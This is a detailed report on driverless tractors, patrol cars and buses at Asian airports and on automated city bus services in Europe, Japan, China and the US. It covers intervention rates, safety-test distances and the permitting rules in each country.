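Three Asian hubs and Narita, Tokyo's second international airport, run vehicles with nobody on board. The airports and airlines reported the numbers in the table themselves. The Hong Kong numbers come from Airport World's *Efficiency driver* (2026) and an interview by Gabriel Higgins of *International Airport Review*. The Japanese numbers come from a report that the airlines JAL and ANA gave to MLIT in August 2026, and the Singapore numbers from ACI Asia-Pacific's *Changi Airport rolls out autonomous tractors* (2026).

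| Airport | Driverless fleet in 2026 | Start of service | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | More than 56 tractors, 8 patrol cars, 6 staff buses | December 2019 | 100 vehicles by the end of 2026, later 200 |
| Tokyo Haneda | 6 ANA tractors, 1 JAL tractor | December 2025 | ANA to have 10 |
| Tokyo Narita | 1 JAL tractor | December 2025 | JAL to have up to 20 in fiscal 2027 |
| Singapore Changi | 2 tractors in January | January 2026 | 24 tractors by 2027 |

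Other airports have started at a lower level of automation. In Dubai, the ground handler dnata introduced tractors that tow up to four containers at 15 km/h on preset routes. It began at level 3 and planned to reach level 4 in early 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *dnata rolls out autonomous vehicles in airport operations*. JAL tested a tractor at Fukuoka at level 3 from April 2026 and at level 4 from July.

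### Hong Kong

Hong Kong's airport authority had trouble recruiting tractor drivers, and it introduced driverless tractors on its easiest road first. The tractors carry bags about 2 km between the ferry pier and Terminal 1 for ferry passengers who change to a flight. Hong Kong, China's *Airport Autonomous Transport System at Hong Kong International Airport* (2021) describes how the authority split this route. In June 2019 it tested the tractors on the section that does not cross the apron. They made more than 150 test trips without causing an accident, and live service started there that December. The authority separately tested the apron section, which has a T-junction with other traffic, before the tractors took over the whole route in September 2020. They drove at 20 km/h, tracked their position to within 15 cm, and sent live images to a control room where staff could order an emergency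 stop.

According to the Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department's *Operationalization of Autonomous Vehicles at the Hong Kong International Airport* (2024), the airport introduced autonomous patrol cars in 2021, cargo towing through a tunnel in 2022, and deliveries into aircraft stands in 2023. Autonomous buses for airport staff also started in 2023. By 2026 the tractors could leave their carts at the stand and drive back by themselves, on programmed routes of 2.7 to 3.5 km.

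These dates show when live service began, which may be before the first run with an empty cab. The department writes that trials started with a driver on board and reduced staffing in stages, but it does not date the last stage. *Autonomous shuttle bus begins service at HK airport*, in The Standard, reports that the first staff bus initially carried an operator. Airport World now describes the whole fleet as level 4.

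The authority says the fleet has driven more than three million kilometres in total. The hypothetical town bus would have to drive that far without an injury crash to demonstrate its safety. The comparison is loose, because the fleet's total combines tractors, patrol cars and buses over seven years of changing software, and because traffic moves more slowly on an apron than on a street.

Steven Yiu, who heads airport operations at the authority, estimates that each tractor does the work of four drivers. This fits a tractor that runs round the clock, since four people on 42-hour weeks would cover the 168 hours in a week. A tractor that worked one shift a day would replace far fewer. The authority paid for the development itself and rents the vehicles to ground handling companies, so no handler had to risk its own money on developing the technology.

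Hong Kong also changed its airport traffic rules to accommodate autonomous vehicles. Human drivers must give way to them unless they are driving an emergency or recovery vehicle. Failing to do so is an offence, according to the Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department's *Autonomous Vehicle Applications at the Hong Kong International Airport* (2023). An airport can impose such a rule because it trains and licenses every driver on the site and can penalise those who break it. A city would find it much harder to make every motorist and cyclist yield to its buses.

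### Haneda and Narita

Japan moved more slowly and published more about what went wrong. ANA first tested its tractors in 2019 with a person ready to take over. MLIT announced the first driverless trial at Haneda in July 2024. Three types of tractor entered level 4 service at the two Tokyo airports on 15 December 2025, according to MLIT.

ANA's tractors, which Toyota Industries makes, carry cargo 1.5 km from a warehouse to three aircraft stands in about seven minutes. Each locates itself using lidar, satellite signals, patterns in the road surface, and magnetic markers like those used by guided port vehicles. Six laser sensors detect obstacles. At a junction on the route, the tractor's control system sends a priority request to the airport's traffic system, and signals stop the human drivers. Part of the system is installed along the road, including signals and cameras at Haneda that MLIT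 paid for.

ANA first reported 1,044 one-way runs to MLIT for October to December 2025, with no accidents and 99.1% completed without help. Its August report covers December 2025 to May 2026, when the tractors made 1,791 runs and needed manual intervention 47 times, or about once every 57 km. ANA gives the completion rate as 97.8%. If each intervention had happened on a separate run, the rate would be about 97.4%, so some runs may have needed help more than once.

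None of the 47 interventions followed a malfunction. Each time, another vehicle or piece of equipment had blocked the way, such as a fuel truck parked at the entrance to the apron or an airport coach that ignored a red signal. The tractor stopped, and a worker nearby drove it on. This is encouraging evidence of safety, although it comes from the operator and covers only about 2,700 km. The labour savings look less promising, because someone has to be close enough to walk over. The traffic was also light, with the fleet averaging about ten one-way runs a day in total as it grew from three tractors to six.

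The tractors also changed the surrounding jobs. Previously one person fetched the cargo, drove it to the stand and came back, which took about half an hour. Now a worker at the warehouse couples the containers, the tractor drives, and staff already at the stand unload them. Yiu described the same change in Hong Kong to Higgins: "You may need to break one process into two." The drive between two handovers is the easiest part to automate, and people still load the aircraft.

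### Crossing the path of an aircraft

The Japanese routes avoid moving aircraft altogether, a restriction that the completion rate does not reflect. ANA reported that its tractors cannot yet cross a taxiway or use the service lanes behind parked aircraft, and that improving the vehicle alone will not solve this. JAL needs such a lane to expand to 20 tractors at Narita, and it is asking for cameras and information from air traffic control. MLIT planned to start testing on these lanes in late 2026 or early 2027, using cameras to identify aircraft, and aims for level 4 there by 2030.

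Entering a stand raises smaller problems. JAL is testing new ground markings at three stands at Narita to give its tractors a defined way in. It also wants staff to park equipment inside the painted lines, because equipment that sticks out slightly can stop a driverless tractor, whereas a human driver would steer around it.

### Puddles, snow and weeds

Narita's operator wants driverless tractors on a 7 km road between its northern and southern cargo areas by March 2027. It has been testing two models there since March 2026, as Jiji Press reported in *Narita Airport Shows Autonomous Cargo Towing Test* (2026). This road stays clear of the apron for most of its length, yet the tests produced a long list of difficulties:

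- Weak mobile reception near a heliport delays the corrections to the satellite position, and tunnels and buildings cut the signal completely. ANA's remedy is magnetic markers.
- Deep puddles hide the road surface that the tractor uses to find its position. Spray from oncoming vehicles can look like an obstacle.
- Weeds that lean over the edge of the road can stop a tractor, so somebody has to cut them regularly.
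- Oncoming loads that are wider than the lane can also register as obstacles.
- Wind from a helicopter could tip over the cargo, and the route crosses the path of the airport's fire engines. ANA had no solution yet for either.

These problems are cheap to fix on a road with one owner. The airport can strengthen the signal, patch the surface and mow the verge along all 7 km, and then the tractors can run there every day.

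Snow is a more serious problem because snow on the ground can look like an obstacle, falling snow can scatter the laser beams and cover the satellite antenna, and a slippery surface lengthens the stopping distance. ANA plans to put one tractor at New Chitose airport in Hokkaido to widen the range of weather conditions in its ODD.

The Hong Kong airport authority says its vehicles can work in all weather. This claim is hard to compare with Japan's list because Hong Kong has no snow and Airport World gives no rain limit for the fleet.

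### Who gives permission?

A port terminal is on private or port authority land, so the company that runs it can generally decide which driverless vehicles to use, subject to workplace safety law. On the airside of an airport, a mistake could damage an aircraft, and the aviation regulator is also involved. There is no international standard for what it should require. The Hong Kong department asked the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, for one in 2023 and again in 2024. In the EU, the aerodrome safety regulation contains nothing specific to autonomous vehicles, according to EasyMile's *Current regulatory landscape*, though EasyMile is a supplier and has an interest in clearer rules.

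Japan's draft scheme requires five approvals from the airport's administrator, covering the staff's driving permits, the vehicle, its automated system, the company, and the operating plan with its ODD and route. The vehicle must stop promptly if it leaves its ODD and must have an emergency stop button on its side. A green light shows that it is driving itself, and a red light shows that it has a problem. If it loses its data connection, it must stop itself in a safe place, and staff go out to it. MLIT revised the airport operating rules in December 2024 for use from January 2025.

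Singapore's regulator, CAAS, gives the most exact test. CAAS's *Guidance on the Use of Autonomous Vehicles at the Airside* (2025) leaves approval of each area and route to the airport operator and sets out how far a new vehicle should drive first. A vehicle that works by day and night covers these distances:

| Phase | Conditions | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Closed area | 1,000 km |
| 1 | Live airside routes, no load | 2,500 km |
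| 2 | Live airside routes, with load | 27,500 km |
| 3 | Remote operator, no load | 5,000 km |
| 4 | Remote operator, with load | 5,000 km |

A person stays on board throughout these 41,000 km. To pass phase 2, the vehicle must complete the distance without contributing to an incident, leaving its route, or needing anyone to intervene to prevent an incident.

CAAS gives an incident rate for each phase, calculated from the distance driven in the same way as the hypothetical bus's crash rate. After 27,500 km without an incident, the airport can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.109 per 1,000 km, or one incident every 9,200 km. If Changi's planned 24 tractors each drove 100 km a day, the fleet could have an incident about every four days and still be consistent with the test result. Most would be minor, because CAAS counts any collision with an object and any departure from the route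 as an incident. The test can reveal a clearly unreliable vehicle, but it cannot show that a driverless tractor hurts fewer people than one with a human driver.

At the rate of its first six months, ANA's fleet at Haneda would need about five years to cover the distance required in phase 2. A vehicle can take a shorter path if the same model has worked at other airports for at least a year and covered 46,000 km there with no incident attributable to it. It then needs at least 12 weeks of live running in Singapore, followed by 8 weeks with the remote control centre.

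A separate rain test requires two hours at an intensity of at least 3 mm in five minutes and half an hour at 5 mm or more. If it hasn't rained hard enough during the trial, the vehicle may start work, but a safety driver must ride along in wet weather until it has passed. CAAS also wants trials in which the remote centre sends the vehicle an unsafe command, and the vehicle should carry out a command only if its own checks find it safe. In Hong Kong, a staff bus has since hit a stationary aircraft tractor after a duty officer's mistaken instruction, as Mok reported in *Driverless shuttle bus hits tow tractor in second Hong Kong airport collision*.

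The United States is more cautious. In February 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airports in CertAlert 24-02, *Autonomous Ground Vehicle Systems (AGVS) Technology on Airports*, that it had not authorised testing, deployment or operation of autonomous vehicles on the airside, and that it had not written its safety standards with such vehicles in mind. The FAA supported tests in a "controlled environment" and asked airports to contact their regional inspector first.

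In May 2025 the agency clarified in *Testing and Demonstrating Autonomous Ground Vehicle Systems (AGVS) at Federally Obligated Airports* (2025) that airports may test autonomous vehicles on aprons, at gates, in parking areas and in remote areas, but not on active runways or taxiways or in the safety areas around them. The airport's owner approves each test. Near moving aircraft, or near staff and vehicles that are not part of the test, a trained person should be in or close to the vehicle and able to take control at any time.

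The FAA counts even daily baggage work as testing if a person can take back control instantly. An American airport can therefore use an automated tractor every day, but only with the kind of supervision that Hong Kong, Tokyo and Singapore introduced the vehicles to avoid. Japan's tractors would not meet the FAA's condition because they stop and wait for a worker to arrive.

In September 2025, the FAA asked industry for advice on autonomous ground vehicles at airports (Military Aerospace, *FAA seeks industry input on autonomous ground vehicle systems for airports*, 2025). In June 2026, its researchers still listed human factors, complex operational tests, radio spectrum and cybersecurity as future work (FAA, *Autonomous Ground Vehicle Systems Research Presentation*, 2026).

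## How far have city buses got?

In late 2026, a few small buses carry passengers on public streets with no staff on board, but most larger buses still need someone who can take the wheel. Closed sites are further ahead. At Zurich Airport, two shuttles drive around the grounds without a human monitor (Borrás, *Zürich Airport deploys L4 autonomous shuttle*, 2026). In cities, too, the first services to run without drivers were those with their own roads.

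### Buses with their own road

The ParkShuttle connects the Kralingse Zoom metro station in Rotterdam with the Rivium business park, 1.8 km away. It opened in 1999, and its small buses carry about 20 people at roughly 30 km/h with no staff on board. They follow magnets in the road surface, as guided vehicles in ports do. Staff in a control room monitor the fleet, and barriers stop cars where the track crosses a street. The drawback is the cost of a road that no other traffic can use. The operator has since replaced the original vehicles, and it is unclear whether the line is carrying passengers in late 2026.

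Japan's first level 4 service with a medium-sized bus on a commercial route is in Hitachi, a city north of Tokyo. The line runs partly on the bed of a closed railway and partly on ordinary streets. Since February 2025, the bus has driven itself along about 6 km of the railway bed, at up to 40 km/h and with a crew member on board. Other traffic can cross the busway but cannot drive along it, so the bus has to handle pedestrian crossings and junctions with and without signals, according to a handbook that MLIT published in July 2025. The ministry does not require the crew member to have a driving licence.

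The town of Eiheiji runs a service with no staff on board. Since May 2023, seven-seat electric carts have followed an induction cable along about 2 km of another former railway, which they share with cyclists and pedestrians. They travel at no more than 12 km/h, make three round trips an hour on weekends and public holidays, and do not run in winter. One person can monitor three carts remotely, while a colleague is ready to go out to them. With all three carts running, two employees look after 21 seats. One driver in a medium-sized bus could carry more people, so Eiheiji has not shown that taking staff off the vehicles saves much labour.

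### Slow shuttles

On public streets, developers at first made up for the lack of a separate road by driving very slowly. For an early Danish trial, the organisers chose three shuttles with six seats and standing room for six, according to a document from Folketinget, the Danish parliament. The shuttles were to drive at 12.5 km/h, and at 15 km/h on some stretches.

Driving slowly limits the harm a shuttle can do, but other drivers don't slow down to match, and impatient ones may pull out to pass. Kolumbus, the public transport authority for the region around Stavanger in Norway, started testing a shuttle in a closed area of the Forus business district in January 2017 and moved it to a public road a year later, according to Kolumbus' *Autonomous future*. In slides about this experience, Kolumbus (2020) called the technology immature and reported that driving at 12–15 km/h had led to queues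 and dangerous overtaking. It concluded that the choice of route was decisive.

Japanese towns have mostly chosen very short routes. MLIT's handbook describes four more services with level 4 permission:

| Place | Route | Top speed | On board | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haneda Innovation City, Tokyo | 800 m within a commercial complex | 10 km/h | One supervisor | Free, by reservation |
| Kamishihoro, Hokkaido | 600 m on a public road | 12 km/h | Nobody | Free, two runs a day, three days a week |
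| Matsuyama | 800 m from a railway station to a ferry port | 35 km/h | One supervisor | 230 yen, about 60 round trips a day |
| Shiojiri | 460 m from the station to the city hall | 35 km/h | One supervisor | Free, 23 January to 7 February 2025 |

Shiojiri's service lasted 16 days, while MLIT listed the other three as regular services in 2025. Kamishihoro's shuttle runs with nobody on board but covers less than 10 km a week. The person who monitors it remotely also goes out to it when something goes wrong, which is practical only because the route is so short.

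Matsuyama comes closest to a normal bus service. Its 60 round trips a day total 96 km, almost as far as the invented town bus travels. The bus has 28 outward-facing sensors that detect obstacles up to 80 metres away, and at 35 km/h it needs only about 21 metres to stop at 0.3 g. A person still drives it at certain times of day and under certain conditions.

The Japanese government wanted about 50 driverless passenger services by around fiscal 2025 and more than 100 by fiscal 2027, and it subsidised 99 local projects in fiscal 2024. The transport ministry (MLIT) acknowledges that most such services cannot cover their costs from fares alone. It advises towns to estimate benefits such as extra spending in nearby shops, so that they can justify paying the difference.

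Newer shuttles elsewhere are faster but still have a person at the controls. In Wolfurt, Austria, a bus began carrying passengers around an industrial park in October 2026. It reaches 30 km/h on main roads and slows to about 10 km/h in places, according to *Selbstfahrender Bus in Wolfurt* (Grundner, 2026). It sometimes stops with a jerk and still needs its safety driver.

Atlanta began a 12-month pilot in June 2026 with a 12-passenger shuttle on a 2-mile (3.2 km) route between a metro station and a walking trail. According to Megginson's *Atlanta launches autonomous transit shuttle service* (2026), the city's transit planners put an attendant on every trip who can take the wheel. The attendant is in effect also a safety driver.

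### Converted buses in ordinary traffic

In 2019 a British consortium led by First Bus tried to buy a ready-made self-driving shuttle for Milton Park, a business park in Oxfordshire, and found none that it could use. According to Clark, Gangoiti and Parkhurst (2024), in *MultiCAV Project Partner Perspectives on the Mi-Link Autonomous Bus Services*, the shuttles did not meet the UK's approval rules for buses, were hard for a regular bus driver to drive by hand, and were too slow for the surrounding traffic. Some partners felt that manufacturers had oversold them. The consortium instead had the British company Fusion Processing fit its automated driving system to an ordinary 15-seat electric minibus.

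In 2023 the minibus drove a circuit inside the park, then a 10 km route on public roads to Didcot Parkway railway station. It reached 40 mph (65 km/h) and handled complex manoeuvres better than the partners had expected. But the safety staff had to intervene "quite often", which disappointed those who had hoped to demonstrate a bus that needed no staff. This admission is credible because the partners had an interest in presenting the trial as a success.

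Some of the difficulties resembled those at Narita. The minibus could not tell harmless roadside plants from real obstacles, so the verges needed more frequent trimming. It also needed clearer road markings than human drivers do, and older traffic lights needed transmitters to send their signals to it. A few times it could not drive itself because it had lost contact with outside systems such as satellite positioning or the mobile network. One day the service started late because nobody on site had the password for the laptop that started the vehicle's systems.

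Scotland's CAVForth used the same supplier's technology in full-size buses. From May 2023, five single-deckers ran at up to 80 km/h on a 22 km route from a park-and-ride site in Fife, across the Forth Road Bridge, to the western edge of Edinburgh. The route was far longer and faster than the shuttle routes, but much of it was on motorway and bus lanes, with hardly any pedestrians. Each bus carried a safety driver and a second employee who looked after the passengers, so it needed twice the staff of an ordinary bus. The operator, Stagecoach, ended the service in February 2025 because too few people used it.

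Other cities have started since. In Munich, an electric bus was due to carry passengers in regular traffic from mid-November 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Fahren ohne Fahrer* ("Driving without a driver", 2026). After a test ride on line 178, Hertel (2026) wrote in *Münchner können Testfahrt machen* that the bus has no driver, or at least no proper one, a qualification that headlines about "driverless" buses often need.

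In Guangzhou, 8.5-metre level 4 buses were in trial service on lines B1 and 383 by 5 December 2026, when a reporter rode one for 广州广播电视台's *全球首款8.5米L4级自动驾驶巴士广州试运营* (2026). The broadcaster calls the model the world's first level 4 bus of that length but gives no route length, speed or staffing. Line B1 may be considerably easier to automate than line 383, because the letter B marks lines that use the city's bus rapid transit corridor, where buses have their own lanes.

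### Tampere

On 24 June 2026 the Finnish city of Tampere removed the safety driver from bus line 301, which connects the Lintuhytti area with tram line 3 at Hervantajärvi. The line had run with a safety driver since November 2025. It is part of the city's regular network, with the same journey planner and payment methods as other buses.

Several restrictions made this possible. The bus follows a predetermined route at no more than 25 km/h and carries up to 12 passengers, who must stay seated and wear seatbelts. Staff monitor it remotely over a permanent audio and video link, and passengers can reach them through an emergency call system (Tamminen, 2026, *Driverless robot bus*). The bus stops by itself when it detects an obstacle, very quickly if necessary, and the city asks other road users to keep their distance.

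The seatbelts protect passengers in a crash and also let the bus brake as hard as a car, because nobody is standing. At 25 km/h this cuts its stopping distance from about 12 metres to less than 7. But braking this hard makes the bus more likely to be hit from behind, which explains the request to keep a distance.

The evidence for the decision is weak. Tamminen says experience and test results show that the service can run safely without a driver, but gives no figures for kilometres driven or interventions. The trial with a safety driver lasted less than eight months. Under the statistical rule described earlier, a few small buses could not have driven nearly far enough in that time to demonstrate a low injury rate. The city must therefore be relying mainly on low speed, seat belts and a familiar route.

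### Stavanger

Stavanger has tried a larger and faster bus. The e-ATAK, from the Turkish manufacturer Karsan, is 8.3 metres long, has 21 seats and can carry up to 52 people, according to Interreg Europe, an EU programme for regional cooperation. The American company Adastec supplies the automated driving system. According to Kolumbus, the bus began running between the city centre and the concert house on 10 May 2022, with a safety driver on board.

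The first route was 2.6 km long and included roundabouts and pedestrian crossings. In 2023 the operators added signalised junctions and a tunnel of about 800 metres, as described in Urban Transport Magazine's *Stavanger as a European real-world testbed*. Satellite signals don't reach the tunnel, so the bus finds its position from its lidar and wheel rotation. Wheel rotation alone would not be enough, because a 1% error would put the bus's estimated position off by about 8 metres at the far end.

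The bus was about 85% autonomous when it started and later reached 99%, according to Computer Weekly's *Norway’s autonomous bus moves into the fast lane*. The safety driver still stepped in for unexpected obstacles and badly parked vehicles, and e-scooters and cyclists remained difficult. If the percentage is a share of distance and each intervention lasts 50 metres, 99% autonomy means one intervention every 5 km, or one on every second trip along the original route. ANA's tractors at Haneda needed help about once every 57 km. Without a safety driver, the vehicle would have to stop each time until someone else resolved the problem.

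In April 2026 the Norwegian Public Roads Administration allowed the operators, Vy and Kolumbus, to run the bus without a safety driver. All the reports agree on this but disagree on what happened next.

Sources disagree on when Karsan's e-Atak bus in Norway began carrying passengers without a driver. Drones' *Autonomous public transportation* gives April, but this is probably the date of the approval, because in May EVMagz still expected the route to open later that month. In July, Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026) also announced a start "later this month", but it drew on a German report of 4 May and may have repeated an old date. Karsan was aiming for the third quarter of 2026, according to Sustainable Bus' *Norwegian authority approves driverless Karsan e-Atak operation without safety driver*.

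The Norwegian approval covers selected sections of the bus line, according to Urban Transport Magazine. Wilkins, in *Norway Approves Autonomous Buses for Public Roads*, describes a loop around a hospital and a university, where the bus must first pass a pilot. This fits with Nordic Edge's *Workshop*, a 2026 event that offered a ride in the bus at Ullandhaug, the university district. IAA Transportation's *Unsupervised Autonomous Scheduled Bus* (2026) describes a route that includes the tunnel and speeds of up to 40 km/h, but this may be the whole line rather than the part where the bus is allowed to drive without a safety driver.

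According to IAA Transportation, the permit removes the requirement for an attendant. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that a person who is not a driver will still ride along to help passengers and deal with unexpected problems. Both can be true, since an operator may choose to put someone on board. Awan (2026), in *Norway launches autonomous bus operations without safety driver*, makes the narrower claim that no safety driver will be "behind the wheel".

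Stavanger most likely has permission for a limited driverless pilot, probably with an attendant at first. Regular passenger service without a safety driver remains unconfirmed, and on 4 July magyarbusz.info (2026) still called the service experimental. Several outlets described Stavanger's bus as the first such bus in Europe, but Tampere's had already been running without a safety driver for four weeks when Teknisk Ukeblad made that claim in July.

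Stavanger also has only one such bus, and Urban Transport Magazine considers expansion to a larger fleet the main open question. Success there does not transfer easily to other cities. Vy operated the same model in Gothenburg, but Teknisk Ukeblad's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss* reported that the organisers gave up the city-centre trial.

### What makes a bus harder than a car?

A robotaxi carries a few seated passengers from door to door. A city bus driver has more passengers to look after and does many jobs besides driving.

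Standing passengers limit how hard a bus can brake. The Danish trial allowed standing but kept the speed very low. Tampere, Matsuyama and Shiojiri count only seats in their capacity, which allows harder braking but makes the buses small. Stavanger's bus can carry 31 standing passengers at up to 40 km/h, so it has to detect hazards much earlier than Tampere's bus. But Tampere would need five buses to carry the passengers of one full Stavanger bus.

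**A long body** sweeps across more of the road in a turn. When a vehicle turns steadily, its rear axle follows a tighter circle than its front axle, and the difference is

cut-in = R − √(R² − L²)

where R is the radius of the front axle's path and L is the distance between the axles. On a turn with a radius of 10 metres, a car with 2.7 metres between its axles cuts in by about 0.4 metres. A midibus with 5 metres cuts in by 1.3 metres, and a full-size bus with 6 metres by 2 metres. A cyclist on the inside of the bend may be clear of the front of the bus and still be in the way of its side. The planning software must therefore check the path of the whole body, and the sensors must cover the sides as well as the road ahead. At Milton Park, the consortium adapted the route of its third planned service for a larger vehicle. Stavanger and Guangzhou chose buses of 8 to 9 metres, between a shuttle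 and the standard 12 metres.

A bus has to pull up within a few centimetres of the kerb where passengers are waiting, whereas a car can keep away from a crowd on the pavement. If the bus brakes at 0.3 g, it can approach at no more than about 15 km/h and still stop for someone who steps off the kerb 5 metres ahead. If it treats everyone near the kerb as a hazard, it may never reach the stop. The ParkShuttle avoids most of this problem with its separate track and platforms.

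Drivers manage the doors with a glance in the mirror. An automated system has to detect whether everyone has got on or off and whether the door has caught a bag or a coat, and decide whether to wait for somebody who is running. A crew member can do this in Hitachi, while the remote staff in Tampere at least have a live picture and can speak to the passengers.

**Fares** are the easiest of these problems. Tampere has a ticket machine beside the door, and Matsuyama accepts only cashless payment. Atlanta, Kamishihoro and the Haneda complex charge nothing, which works for a trial but doesn't settle how a town would pay for a permanent service.

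Wheelchair users may need a ramp, a space and help securing the chair. Atlanta's shuttle is accessible and always has an attendant. The minibus at Milton Park had safety staff and a folding seat that made room for a wheelchair. Tampere's buses, which no longer carry staff, have room for prams but no ramp or wheelchair space, according to Kaleva's *Robottibussit huristelevat nyt Tampereella ilman turvakuljettajia* (2026). They therefore exclude some of the people who depend most on public transport. An automatic ramp would solve part of this problem, but someone would still have to confirm that the chair is secure before the bus moves off.

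**Evacuation** is rarely needed but hard to manage remotely. Suppose the Stavanger bus caught fire halfway through its 800-metre tunnel with 52 people on board. The nearest exit could be 400 metres away, more than five minutes at a normal walking pace and much longer for someone who cannot walk well. Somebody would have to open the doors, direct passengers to an exit and stop other traffic. Such a fire is very unlikely, because the bus spends only 72 seconds in the tunnel on each trip at 40 km/h, but if it happened, stopping the bus would not be enough to keep passengers safe. Remote staff can speak to passengers, as in Tampere, but cannot carry anyone out. The non-driving helper that Teknisk Ukeblad describes in Stavanger would be most useful in this situation.

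Japan's economy ministry will test driverless public buses from fiscal 2027, which starts in April 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Japan to test driverless buses for public transit from fiscal year 2027* (2026). The ministry invited bus operators, vehicle makers and developers of remote monitoring systems to apply by 29 July 2026. Until now, Japan's level 4 tests have used either small vehicles or a driver on board. In the new trial, developers must automate the doors and destination displays as well as the driving, and remote staff will watch over the passengers.

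## What do the rules allow, and where does level 3 fit?

In most countries, different authorities decide whether a driverless bus is safe, where it may drive, and who is responsible for it, so an operator may need several permits before it can carry passengers.

Traffic law long assumed that every vehicle has a driver. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that binds most European countries, still requires one. Since July 2022, however, an automated driving system can meet that requirement if it complies with the rules of the country where it operates. Those national rules attach the approval to different things:

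| | Vehicle | Place | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Transport ministry sets conditions for each vehicle | Part of those conditions | Prefectural safety commission approves the operating plan |
| Germany | Federal authority approves the vehicle | State authority approves the operating area | Vehicle's keeper applies and appoints a technical supervisor |
| Norway | One trial permit | Same permit | Same permit |
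| Britain | Transport secretary authorises the vehicle | Passenger permit names the areas | Permit belongs to the operator |
| China (buses) | Industry ministry admits the model | Fixed routes with enclosed or simple roads | Operator files a safety plan with local authorities |
| EU approval rules | Approval of the vehicle type | Left to member states | Left to member states |
| UN Regulation 185 | Approval of the vehicle type | Left to each country | Left to each country |

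### Japan: an ODD for each vehicle

Japan's transport ministry assigns every automated vehicle a set of "driving environment conditions", the legal form of its ODD. According to the ministry's July 2025 handbook, these can cover the type of road, the surroundings, rain, snow and fog, daylight, and whether anyone has to be ready to drive. The system must not operate outside the conditions, and it must be able to stop the vehicle safely when they no longer hold. Because the conditions include the place, a town that buys the same bus as another town cannot simply reuse that town's approval for a different street.

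The operator needs a separate permit, which Japan introduced in April 2023. The prefecture's public safety commission, which supervises the police, reviews the operating plan and asks the mayors along the route for their views. It can later give the operator orders or withdraw the permit. The operator must appoint a supervisor, who may ride in the vehicle or watch it remotely. Japanese law therefore allows a bus with no staff on board, although four of the six level 4 services described earlier carry staff.

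A service that charges fares also needs approval under the law on transport businesses. A free service does not, which may be one reason several Japanese shuttles charge no fare.

Hitachi's bus passed through all of these stages in about ten weeks. The ministry's regional office granted the driving conditions on 26 November 2024, the safety commission issued its permit on 18 December, and the transport office approved the changed business plan on 24 January 2025. Passengers boarded on 3 February. The project had started in fiscal 2021, so the permits took up only a small part of it.

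Level 4 permission covers only the 6.1 km of busway on the 8.7 km line. The operator schedules eight automated runs on weekdays, between about 8:00 and 17:00. On the ordinary streets at the ends of the line, a qualified person still has to drive or supervise. Although 70% of the line is closed to other traffic, automation therefore doesn't reduce the number of drivers needed unless the operator shortens the line, changes staff along the way, or gets approval for the remaining 30%.

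Japan approves the vehicle separately from its operator, so a small town such as Eiheiji can run driverless carts without having to prove the engineering itself. Several companies built Eiheiji's carts and their control systems, and a national research institute applied for the vehicle approval on their behalf, because a consortium cannot apply. A company that the town part-owns runs the service and holds the operating permit.

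### Germany, Britain and the Nordic countries

Germany's law on autonomous driving took effect in July 2021, and an ordinance with the details followed in 2022. The Federal Motor Transport Authority checks that the vehicle can drive without a person on board and can reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The vehicle's keeper, such as a bus company, then asks the responsible authority in its federal state to approve a "defined operating area", which may be a single bus line or a whole district. The keeper must also appoint a technical supervisor, a qualified person outside the vehicle who can switch the system off or approve a manoeuvre.

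Suppose the operator of the invented town bus wants to add two stops on a new street. In Germany, the state authority would have to approve the larger area. The federal authority would need to review the bus again only if the new street had something the vehicle's existing approval did not cover, such as a tram crossing.

The EU's 2022 approval rules cover only the vehicle. A manufacturer can get approval for a "hub-to-hub" bus, but member states still decide where such vehicles may drive and need not open any route. At first the rules also covered only small production runs, up to 1,500 cars of each type a year.

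Sweden had not opened its roads to regular automated services by September 2026. It allows automated vehicles only in trials, according to Timbro's *Vem är det som kör, egentligen?* (2026) ("Who is driving, really?"). Timbro, a free-market think tank that campaigns for faster deployment, argues that EU law does not prevent regular services and that Swedish municipalities can block permits arbitrarily. It wants the state to decide on operating areas instead. But a municipality may have good reasons to object, since it knows where its lane markings have faded and where schoolchildren cross. Japan compromises by asking mayors for their views without letting them decide.

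Norway also relies on trials, but it has allowed more within them. Its 2017 law on testing self-driving vehicles came into force in January 2018. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration grants each permit to a named applicant for a particular trial, and the law calls for testing to proceed gradually as the technology matures. Under this approach, Stavanger's bus went from running with a safety driver in 2022 to having permission to run without one in 2026. But a trial permit gives no certainty to a city that wants to order thirty buses and run them for fifteen years.

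Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up separate procedures for authorising vehicles and permitting passenger services. A passenger service permit specifies the areas, the vehicles, any conditions and how long it lasts, up to five years. If the service resembles a taxi or a franchised bus line, the local licensing or transport body must consent. When deciding on a permit, ministers must consider whether the service is likely to improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled passengers, which matters for small buses with no ramp and no staff. The government planned to open the permit scheme for pilots in spring 2026 and to bring the rest of the Act into force in the second half of 2027. Earlier trials, including the one at Milton Park, could run under ordinary traffic law because each bus had a driver on board.

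### China: easy routes for buses, fewer staff for taxis

China's rules contain the most explicit preference for restricted routes. Under the Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), automated buses may run on fixed routes with "physically enclosed, relatively enclosed, or simple road conditions". Automated taxis may operate wherever traffic conditions are good and safety is controllable. The ministry urges caution in automating other passenger road transport, such as long-distance coaches, and forbids automated vehicles from carrying dangerous goods.

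The staffing rules are stricter for buses than for taxis. Every automated bus must carry a driver or a safety officer who can take control in an emergency. A fully autonomous taxi may run with no staff on board if the city government approves and there is at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles.

An operator with thirty buses in service therefore needs thirty officers on board, as many as it would need drivers, so it pays for the automated system without saving any wages. A company with thirty driverless taxis needs as few as ten officers. The buses are allowed only on the easiest roads, but this does not reduce the number of staff they need.

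The ministry gives no reason for the difference. A bus crash can hurt more people, and passengers may need help getting off, but an attendant who can't drive could give that help. The ministry asks for an officer trained to take over the vehicle.

The guidelines require an officer on board "highly automated" taxis and allow remote supervision only for "fully autonomous" ones. In China's own standard, which the guidelines use, these terms mean level 4 and level 5. Read literally, the guidelines would therefore allow remote supervision only for a taxi that can drive everywhere, which no robotaxi can. Timbro nevertheless counts driverless traffic in about twenty Chinese cities, so local authorities evidently do not apply the guidelines that way.

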